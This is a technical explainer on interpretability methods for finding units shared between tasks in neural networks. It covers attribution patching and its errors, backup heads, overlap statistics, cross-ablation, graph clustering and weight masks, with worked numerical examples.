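Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each unit. That's easy for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But a neuron has a separate activation at every token, and researchers often want to test each one. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take a month.

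Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. The score of neuron i is

$$\text{score}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where z is the neuron's activation and L is the task metric, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is". If the activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.4, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The neuron's response to the plural noun adds an estimated 0.6 to the lead of "are" over "is".

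Researchers run the model once on each prompt to get the activations, and use one backward pass to get the gradients for every neuron. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron B responds most strongly to the plural, but its output doesn't affect the verb. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but has the same activation in both prompts, so it can't distinguish them. Only neuron A has an activation that both differs between the prompts and affects the verb.

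Researchers usually treat these scores as a first screening. Kramár and colleagues rank the units by the size of their scores and then patch the top ones for real, which exposes the false positives. It does nothing for false negatives, since nobody patches a unit with a low score. The surviving units form a list for each task, and researchers can compare the lists with overlap statistics. (In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron's score also has to reflect how often the router selects its expert.)

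### How closely the estimate matches real patching

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to measure how well a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task. They keep only the circuit of parts the method scores highest, replace the activations of all other parts with those from an alternative prompt, and check whether the model's behavior changes. The score is the gap between the reduced model's behavior and the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A perfect score is zero, and randomly chosen parts score about 0.7.

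On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, exact patching of the connections between components scored 0.02 and attribution patching scored 0.03, where lower is better. In the larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching did much worse than attribution patching, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Attribution patching also considers each connection separately, so it shares this weakness. Averaging its gradients over several points between the two prompts lowered its Qwen score to 0.02.

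*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites this benchmark as evidence that attribution patching approximates real interventions well for neurons. The benchmark's best scores are for connections, so it supports that claim less than the citation suggests. When attribution patching scored whole components, the gap was 0.28 to 0.38 in nine of eleven cases and 0.69, close to random, in the other two. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, which count all of a component's outgoing connections against it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* also checks its top neurons with real ablations, which is better evidence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has since extended the benchmark to single MLP neurons.

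Other studies compare the estimate with real patching one unit at a time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) did this for fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components in each, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the spread of true effects. The estimate also ranked the components only roughly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate.

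The errors were 15 to 22 percent for indirect object identification and 42 to 69 percent for recalling facts, where the researchers had altered the prompts more crudely by inserting a random token. A list of the top units will therefore be fairly accurate for the first task and full of mistakes for the second. Mistakes in either list tend to lower the overlap between them, so the tasks will seem to share fewer units than they do.

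How closely estimated effects match real ones depends just as much on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between the two of 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, which rose to 0.956 when they changed the backward pass to treat attention weights and some other quantities as constants.

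### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. This fails badly where a function has saturated, or flattened out. For example, the weight that an attention head gives to a token follows an S-shaped curve as that token's score rises. If the score is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of 0.50. But the curve's gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, which is more than thirty times too small.

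The gradient on the alternative prompt, where the curve is steepest, is 0.25 and gives an estimate of 1.5, which is three times too large. Kramár and colleagues use the gradient on the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the gradient on the alternative prompt.

Cancellation causes a different error. A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives a total of 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

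Both errors hide units that matter, and they may not affect every task equally. If a unit is saturated in one task but not in another, it will seem specific to the second. To handle saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the steps after that. To handle cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

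Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimate comes from the layers after the unit. They correct for it with a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes along the way. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version cut the error on indirect object identification from 20 percent to under 4, but the error on factual recall fell only from 53 percent to 49.

### Redundant units

Exact patching avoids the gradient problems, but it can still miss a unit that has a substitute. Suppose the output for task A is max(u, v), the larger of two units' activations, and that both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. If a researcher sets only u to 0, the output is still max(0, 1) = 1. The same happens if only v is set to 0. The output drops to 0 only when both are set to 0.

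Now suppose the output for task B is max(u, w), where w is also 1. Removing u leaves both tasks intact, so u seems to serve neither task even though it serves both. If the output for task B is instead just u, removing u breaks B but not A, so u looks as if it serves only B.

Patching in the opposite direction solves this problem. The researcher runs the alternative prompt, where every unit is 0, and restores only u to 1. Both outputs rise to 1, which shows that u serves both tasks. But this direction misses units that only work together. If the output is the smaller of u and v, restoring u alone gives min(1, 0) = 0, so u appears not to matter. Setting u to 0 on the original prompt does reveal its importance, so researchers need to patch in both directions to catch both cases.

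An attention head's weights on all tokens must add up to 1. If two tokens carry the same information and one loses weight, the other gains it, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for either token is then close to zero. The method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing such tokens together. As expected for a method that estimates this joint effect, it made estimates for single components worse in 12 of the 13 cases that Zhang and Wang tested.

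### When later layers compensate

Language models contain many functions like max(u, v), but more complicated. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, which made up for part of the loss.

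They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so encourages backups to form, doesn't explain the effect here because this model was trained without it.

Backup units can compensate almost completely for ablated ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name in indirect object identification. In the intact model, the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added up. Meyes and colleagues saw the same pattern in their digit network, where removing two neurons together did more damage than the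 sum of removing each alone.

A backup that does nothing until the main heads fail is especially hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant unit can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. Their method compares the effect of removing a unit when the main heads are gone with the effect when they are present. In the example with max(u, v), removing v lowers the output by 1 when u is gone and by 0 when u is present, so v scores 1. An irrelevant unit scores 0.

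With this score, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the result depends on removing the right heads. However, the method requires already knowing the main heads.

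Ahmad and colleagues think that "taking over" is the wrong description. In their account, the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and they simply have less to oppose when it weakens. The contribution of a component r to the correct answer follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where λ is the dose from before, own is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those had a negative γ. They fitted the lines on three doses and then predicted two others, with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range.

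A backup head can fit the same line. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the head contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 1 at a dose of 0. The disagreement is over whether a component switches on at a threshold or responds gradually. For these components, the evidence favours a gradual response, although the lines level off past a dose of −1.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each source of the repair separately. When they ablated the ten most important name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. Other components added 0.51 by contributing more, and the rescaling before the output accounted for most of the rest.

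They also found that repair is weaker in larger models. In six Pythia models, they compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. For this task at least, ablating single heads measures their contribution more accurately in larger models. A study could therefore find more shared units in a large model than in a small one simply because repair masks fewer of them in the large model.

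Removing units in combination would reveal those missed by removing them one at a time, but the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and a million neurons form half a trillion. A trained mask avoids testing each combination by learning which parts of the network can be removed together. But one such method needs so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it on only the two smallest of the four standard language models in their benchmark.

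## How can one test that a unit is really shared?

Suppose a researcher lists the 100 most important neurons for arithmetic and the 100 most important for French translation, and 30 neurons appear on both lists. Those 30 are only candidates for shared units, because any two lists can overlap by chance and some entries on each list are mistakes. The researcher still has to show that the overlap exceeds chance and that performance on both tasks drops without those neurons.

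### Measuring overlap

The set fraction is the share of one list that also appears on the other. When the lists differ in length, its value depends on which length we divide by. If 50 neurons matter for arithmetic, 200 for translation and 40 for both, those 40 make up 80 percent of the arithmetic list but only 20 percent of the translation list. The Jaccard index has a single value for each pair of lists, here 40/(50 + 200 − 40), or 0.19.

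For two lists of equal length, a set fraction f and a Jaccard index J convert into each other:

$$J = \frac{f}{2-f}, \qquad f = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that the lists share two thirds of their neurons, and an index of 0.05 means that they share about 10 percent. Confusing the Jaccard index with the percentage of shared neurons therefore changes the result by almost a factor of two when the overlap is small.

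Two random lists of lengths |A| and |B|, taken from N neurons, have |A| × |B| / N neurons in common on average. In a network with 100,000 neurons, two lists of 100 should have 0.1 in common, so an overlap of 30 neurons is 300 times what chance predicts. A single common neuron is much weaker evidence of sharing, since about one in ten pairs of random lists has at least one. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks, which form 1,035 pairs. If each task had a random list of 100 neurons from a network of this size, about 100 of those pairs would have at least one neuron in common by chance.

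Chance overlap grows quickly with the share of neurons selected:

| Share of neurons on each list | Chance set fraction | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |

The overlap expected by chance is also high for attention heads, because a model has far fewer heads than neurons. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled heads until a model's storytelling resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Disabling one set of heads produced the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia, and disabling another produced the fluent but incoherent speech of Wernicke's aphasia. Typically, 54 percent of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, but overall the number of shared heads was only three times what chance would give.

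The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to appear on a list. If the 100 neurons listed for each task all come from the same layer of 5,000, the expected overlap by chance is 2 neurons instead of 0.1. Random lists should therefore include as many neurons from each layer as the real ones do.

A network's starting weights can also favour some neurons before training. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) checks for this by selecting important neurons for different classes of input in trained models and in models with random weights. Many of the same neurons were selected in both. Training increased the overlap between classes most when the classes were similar, such as two categories of vehicles. This increase is better evidence of sharing than the raw overlap.

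### What an overlap of 25 percent means

*SelectInfer* is a method for running language models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama3.2-3B by how active they were during question answering, summarisation and translation. They kept the top 40 percent for each task. The lists for different tasks overlapped by 24 to 26 percent, which they take as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons. They give no formula for overlap, though, and the conclusion depends on it:

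| If the percentage is | Chance level | 24–26% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| a set fraction | 40% | less overlap than chance |
| a Jaccard index | 25% | exactly as much as chance |
| a share of all neurons in the layer | 16% | more than chance, with 60–65% of each list in common |

If the value is a Jaccard index, the lists for translation and summarisation overlap as much as two random lists would.

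The same paper also reports a 68 to 72 percent overlap between tasks, again for the top 40 percent of neurons in the same model. This can't be a share of the layer, because two sets that each contain 40 percent of the layer can't share more than 40 percent of it. By either of the other measures, the overlap is far above chance. Kabakibo and colleagues treat the higher figure as evidence of general-purpose neurons and the lower one as evidence of specialised neurons, yet they describe the two measurements in almost the same words. If the higher figure is a fraction of each task's top neurons, the shared neurons make up 27 to 29 percent of the layer, so the different denominators might explain most of the gap.

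As a second baseline, they split each task's prompts into ten groups of ten, made a list from each group, and compared the lists within each task. The overlap ranged from 59 percent for question answering to 70 percent for summarisation. Two tasks that depended on exactly the same neurons should overlap about as much as two samples of one task, so these figures are roughly the most overlap we can expect between tasks.

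Overlap between two tasks can be measured on a scale from chance overlap to same-task overlap. If chance is 10 percent and same-task overlap is 50 percent, two tasks that overlap by 30 percent are halfway between unrelated and identical.

For a fair comparison, every list has to come from the same number of prompts, because a list from 10 prompts is noisier than one from 100, and noise lowers the overlap. This may be why the higher cross-task figure, from 100 prompts per task, is at least as high as most of the same-task overlaps.

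All of these lists rank neurons by activity, which doesn't show that a task depends on them. The active neurons do matter as a group. With 70 percent of the neurons loaded, the model scored 11.6 on a question-answering test when the researchers chose the neurons by activity and 0.3 when they chose them at random. But this doesn't show whether question answering needs the neurons on the translation list.

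### The cutoff changes the answer

Overlap also depends on how many top-ranked neurons a researcher compares. Suppose two tasks in a network of 100,000 neurons both depend most on the same 50 general-purpose neurons. Each task depends next on 50 neurons of its own, and the remaining neurons rank in random order. The top 50 neurons for each task overlap by 100 percent, the top 100 by 50 percent and the top 1,000 by about 6 percent. A single cutoff could make the overlap look complete or very small, so it is better to report it at several cutoffs, each with its own chance level.

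In this example, all the overlap above chance comes from general-purpose neurons. One way to remove them is to compare more than two tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks and drops any neuron that is on all seven lists. A neuron is very unlikely to be on all seven by chance. However, a neuron that six of the tasks need would still count as task-specific. The filter also depends on the choice of tasks. If all of them were multiple-choice tests, it would remove neurons that only help with choosing between options.

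### Removing one task's units and testing the other

Cross-ablation tests dependence directly. A researcher removes the units on task A's list and measures performance on task B, then does the reverse. As a control, the researcher also removes random units, the same number from the same layers. The possible patterns suggest different explanations:

| Removing A's units harms | Removing B's units harms | Likely explanation |
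|---|---|---|
| only A | only B | Double dissociation: the tasks depend on separate units |
| A and B | only B | A is a step within B, or B is easier to disrupt |
| A and B | A and B | Shared units, general-purpose units or broad damage |
| neither | neither | The lists missed important units, or backups took over |

A dissociation in only one direction is weak evidence because the tasks may differ in difficulty. If translation is more fragile than arithmetic, almost any damage will hurt translation more. A double dissociation, in which removing other units also hurts arithmetic more, is much stronger evidence because translation's fragility can't explain both results.

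A researcher can test the 30 common neurons from the opening example by removing only those neurons. If performance on both tasks drops much more than it does after the control, the group is shared. This doesn't prove that each neuron in it is shared, because 15 of them might serve only arithmetic and the other 15 only translation. Proving that requires ablating single neurons or smaller groups, and backup units can mask the effects.

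Saha and colleagues measure double dissociation with an index. Let the own drop be the loss of accuracy on a task when the researcher removes that task's units, and the other drop the loss when the researcher removes the other task's units. Then

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{own}}, \Delta_B^{\text{own}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{other}}, \Delta_B^{\text{other}}),\ 0\big)$$

If the own drops are 0.60 and 0.50 and the other drops are 0.10 and 0.05, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. An index of 0 can mean either that both tasks collapse together or that neither ablation did anything, so the four drops are worth reporting too.

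An index of 0 for neurons also can't distinguish reuse from unrelated computations packed into the same neurons. In Saha and colleagues' networks with an S-shaped activation function, a search over directions raised the index for two unrelated tasks from 0.00 to 0.47. The same search failed to separate tasks with a known step in common. In the basic task, the network reported which of two stimuli was stronger. In another it made the same judgement with a delay between the stimuli, and in a third it had to ignore distracting stimuli as well. Even with the best settings, pairing the basic task with either of the others gave an index of at most 0.002 in these networks and 0.05 in networks with a different activation function. This is expected if the tasks reuse the common step, because no choice of directions can remove that step from only one task.

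A flexible search might also create a separation that isn't there. To check, Saha and colleagues used networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. The learned directions gave an index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random directions that stretched the activations by the same amounts and 0.01 for directions learned from shuffled answers. They also found a single direction that tracked the motion evidence well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information can therefore be present in a direction that the network doesn't depend on.

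Broad damage to the model is harder to rule out. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in models whose activations are used to predict human brain activity. Removing a core set of parameters made the brain predictions worse, but it also made the models far worse at predicting text, so general damage may explain the loss. The paper suggests removing different numbers of parameters and comparing lesions that reduce overall performance equally. If removing the arithmetic neurons harms translation no more than an equally damaging removal of other neurons, the arithmetic neurons have no special role in translation.

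The aphasia experiments may have the same problem. When removing a head made a model's answers more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made them more like Wernicke's too (rank correlation 0.93). The lesioned models also did worse on new prompts, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The shared heads may therefore serve text generation in general rather than two particular language functions.

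### From shared importance to shared computation

Even a perfect cross-ablation shows only that two tasks need the same unit. A neuron has the same input and output weights in every task, but different information can activate it in each one, and different later units can use its output.

One can test whether two tasks share a unit by copying its activation from one task to the other. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for plural nouns and 0.5 for singular ones when a model chooses between "are" and "is", and the model also needs this neuron to choose between "them" and "it". A researcher copies the 0.5 from a verb prompt with a singular noun into a pronoun prompt with a plural noun. If the neuron represents number in both tasks, the answer should move from "them" towards "it".

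Now suppose the second task is recognising French, and the neuron is strongly active on French text. Ablation would still harm both tasks, and copying in the 0.5 would still change the output. But the change would make the text seem less French, which has nothing to do with whether a noun is singular. To show that the unit is shared, the change must therefore match the meaning of the copied value. The adding feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a test of this kind, because swapping in a different sum changed the predicted year by the right amount.

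A useful control is to copy a value with the same meaning, for example by copying the activation for a plural noun into another prompt with a plural noun. This should change nothing. A general-purpose neuron with a steady output would also pass this control, so only the predicted change from copying a value with a different meaning is evidence for reuse.

Researchers can also compare a unit's inputs and outputs across tasks. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can divide a neuron's input into contributions from earlier components, ignoring the rescaling between layers. If three attention heads supply 80, 10 and 10 percent of the input in task A, and 10, 10 and 80 percent in task B, the cosine similarity of the two profiles is only 0.26, where 1 means identical proportions. For outputs, researchers can block the neuron's path to one later unit at a time and compare which paths matter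 in each task.

A unit can be reused even when its inputs come from different sources. For example, an adding unit might receive its numbers from one head in a plain sum and from another in a citation. The researcher still has to check whether the two heads supply the same kind of information.

### Modules in the wiring

Each of these tests needs two tasks that a researcher has chosen in advance. Graph methods look for modules in the connections instead, so they can find groups that nobody thought to test. Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each link between neighbouring layers has the absolute value of the weight as its strength. They then use spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with a low normalised cut:

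$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W is the total strength of the links leaving a group, and vol is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. If two groups have vol 10 and 20, and the links between them have a total strength of 2, the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/20 = 0.3. Two groups with no links between them have an n-cut of 0.

A random network can divide into clusters fairly well if a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. They compared networks by n-cut, which is lower when the clusters are more cleanly separated. Small networks trained with dropout or with pruning, which removes the smallest weights, often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles. Large image classifiers had a lower n-cut than at least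 99 of their 100 shuffles.

The difference between trained and shuffled networks can be small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, reports an average n-cut of 1.84 for digit classifiers trained with dropout, compared with 2.04 after shuffling. With four groups, this means that on average 46 percent of a group's connection strength leads outside the group, compared with 51 percent after shuffling. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

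In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed each group's neurons from one layer at a time to test whether such groups do anything distinct. They compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of the groups were very important. The average group was also more important than a random one in VGG-16, an image classifier, but not in ResNet18. Removing a group didn't selectively harm particular image classes, and in VGG-16 the damage was spread more evenly over the classes than the damage from removing random groups. The neurons in a group tended to respond strongly to the same artificial images, so they may detect related visual features that many classes need.

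### Neurons that link several modules

Spectral clustering puts every neuron in exactly one group, so it can't identify a shared neuron by itself. The participation coefficient measures how evenly a neuron's links are spread across the groups. It comes from network science, where *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* defines it as

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s}\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

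where $k_{is}$ is the number of links from node i to module s, and $k_i$ is its total number of links. For neurons, *On the information-theoretic formulation of network participation* (2023) gives the natural extension, which replaces the number of links with their total strength. If a neuron has links of strength 6 to one module, 3 to a second and 1 to a third, then

P = 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

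A neuron's participation coefficient is 0 if all its links are in one module and 0.67, the maximum for three modules, if they are split equally among all three. *Classes of complex networks defined by role-to-role connectivity profiles* classifies nodes that are very well connected within their own module as provincial hubs up to 0.30, connector hubs from there to 0.75, and global hubs above that. No neuron in a three-module network can be a global hub, so these fixed cutoffs don't transfer well to networks with few modules.

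P also depends on the density of a node's own module, according to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), and on the sizes of the modules. In a network with two modules that hold 80 and 20 percent of all link strength, a neuron that connects at random gets P = 0.32. If the modules are equally large, the same neuron gets 0.50. A neuron's score therefore needs to be compared with scores from shuffled networks, just as an n-cut does.

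Neurons in different layers of a transformer connect through the residual stream, so researchers have to calculate the strength of each link from how well the direction one neuron writes matches the direction another reads. Superposition creates many small links between unrelated features, and these can raise P for a neuron that serves only one module. A high P is a reason to ablate a neuron, but it doesn't show that several modules depend on it.

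### Grouping by inputs or by effects

A neuron's incoming and outgoing links can give different scores. If a neuron receives 90 percent of its input strength from one module and 10 percent from another, its incoming P is 0.18. If it sends equal strength to both modules, its outgoing P is 0.50. The neuron would belong to one module based on its inputs but be shared based on its outputs.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested whether this distinction matters for finding modules. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that learned the task reasonably well. They then measured how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was, instead of using the weights. Upstream measures compared what drives the neurons: whether their activity rises and falls together, or whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. Downstream measures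 compared what the neurons affect: whether they change the same outputs, or whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the other. Each of these four measures had a normalised and an unnormalised version, making eight in total.

For each measure, the neurons were grouped to maximise a modularity score Q, the share of total similarity that falls within groups minus the share expected by chance. For example, if 80 percent of the similarity falls within two groups of equal weight, where chance would give 50 percent, Q is 0.3.

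The upstream measures usually produced similar groupings of neurons, and so did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. A neuron can therefore be well inside one module under one definition and between two modules under the other. Ablation measures effects, so its results are closer to the downstream grouping, while a method that groups neurons by what activates them may find quite different modules.

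The same disagreement appeared in 500 networks with random weights, and training reduced it only slightly. Learned specialisation is therefore not its main cause, at least in networks this small.

Dropout raised the modularity score Q the most, although the researchers had expected it to spread each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another. Ablating a shared neuron can then have little effect because its copies compensate, as backup heads do in language models.

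## What do small networks trained on known tasks share?

Nobody knows in advance which steps two tasks have in common inside a language model, so it's hard to say whether 30 shared neurons are many or few. With small networks, the researcher designs the tasks and so knows which steps they share. If a network has to add two separate pairs of numbers, one adder is enough, and the researcher can check whether training produced one or two.

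### Training a mask over frozen weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for the individual weights a network needs for one subtask. They chose weights over neurons because two functions can use different weights of the same neuron, with the neuron doing little more than passing signals along. Ablating that neuron harms both functions, even though each can be removed separately through its own weights.

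The search has three steps:

1. Train the network on the whole problem, such as adding and multiplying, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero.
3. Train only the switches, on addition examples alone, with a penalty that pushes them towards off.

The weights still switched on at the end are the network's module for addition.

A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Csordás and colleagues therefore give each weight i a trainable number $l_i$ and keep the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. On every training step they draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and compute

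$$s_i = \sigma\left(l_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)$$

The weight stays on for that step if $s_i$ is above 0.5. If the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, the subtracted term is 1.88. A weight with $l_i = 2.2$ then gets $s_i = 0.58$ and stays on, while a weight with $l_i = 1$ gets 0.29 and is turned off. The forward pass uses the hard 0 or 1, but the backward pass uses the gradient of the smooth $s_i$. Intermediate values in the forward pass would let the mask rescale weights and create a function that the original network never had.

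The penalty is a constant α times the sum of all the $l_i$. If α is too small, both masks keep weights they don't need, and the subtasks seem to share more than they do. If it is too large, the masks lose essential weights. The researchers raised α until accuracy on the full problem began to fall, then lowered it slightly. Two masks trained for the same subtask in an image classifier had an average Jaccard index of 0.93, so the method gives fairly stable results.

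An inverted mask removes the weights that the original mask kept. Running the network on multiplication with the addition mask tests whether addition's weights are enough for multiplication, and inverting the mask tests whether multiplication can work without them. The inverted test is easy to interpret only when the two sets of weights don't overlap, because removing one essential shared weight in the output layer could ruin both functions.

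Csordás and colleagues judged networks by whether they use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights wherever they need the same function (reuse).

### One adder or two

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They used feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

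With the mask for one function in place, the other function dropped to at most 3 percent accuracy in both experiments. The inverted masks gave very different results in the two experiments:

| Task | Weights removed | Feedforward accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Those for adding | Add 13%, multiply 69% | Add 2%, multiply 6% |
| Add or multiply | Those for multiplying | Add 20%, multiply 17% | Add 1%, multiply 2% |
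| Two separate sums | Those for a + b | a + b 20%, c + d 94% | a + b 2%, c + d 100% |
| Two separate sums | Those for c + d | a + b 92%, c + d 21% | a + b 99%, c + d 2% |

Adding and multiplying depended on common weights, while the two sums used nearly independent weights even though they are the same function. An engineer would want roughly the opposite, with weights reused for the same function and kept separate for different ones.

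Most of the sharing between addition and multiplication was in the input and output layers. Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the Jaccard index couldn't exceed 1/3.8, or 0.26, so a low index here is weak evidence of specialisation.

The two sums can't share weights in the first and last layers because their inputs and outputs are separate. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inversion in the hidden layers only, keeping the input and output weights that the full problem needs. Without the hidden weights for a + b, the LSTM still got c + d right 97 percent of the time and a + b only 16 percent. The feedforward network scored 62 and 7 percent respectively, a weaker separation in the same direction.

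To check whether the method could find shared weights, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received and returned both sums in the same form. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in the hidden layers. A single adder would therefore have worked for both sums, but ordinary training hadn't produced one.

It is harder to explain why both sums stayed at around 90 percent accuracy when the researchers removed only the hidden weights for one sum and left all the input and output weights in place. The network may contain several subnetworks that can each add, and the mask may have found only one of them. The feedforward networks were much larger than the task required, and spare subnetworks would resemble the backup heads that language models develop.

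### Relearning what the network already has

Csordás and colleagues next trained a network on tasks that should have encouraged more weight reuse. It learned to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels scrambled in a fixed way, then with another scrambling, and so on. Only the first layer has to change to undo each scrambling, so the rest of the network could have stayed the same. The researchers reset the first layer for every new task so that it could always change. Yet the tasks shared less than 20 percent of the weights until the network began to run out of free ones. The later layers shared much more only when the researchers set the masks to favour old weights from the start.

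They think this happens because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, and an ordinary weight matrix has to move and transform information at the same time. Learning the function again may be easier than learning to deliver a second input to the existing copy.

The researchers also looked for reuse in a network that translates commands from a small artificial language, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions. They trained the network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights for the "jump" action, which suggests that the network had learned separate patterns for particular combinations. But even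 a network with one general routine for "twice" might need some weights to connect "jump" to it, and the mask would remove those too. The drop in performance is therefore weaker evidence against reuse than the two adders are.

### Recurrent networks that reuse a memory

Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks reuse computations across tasks. In one experiment, a network with 256 neurons learned 20 tasks at once, including responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, and remembering it through a delay. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied between stimuli within each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. They found more than ten clusters, most of them involved in several related tasks.

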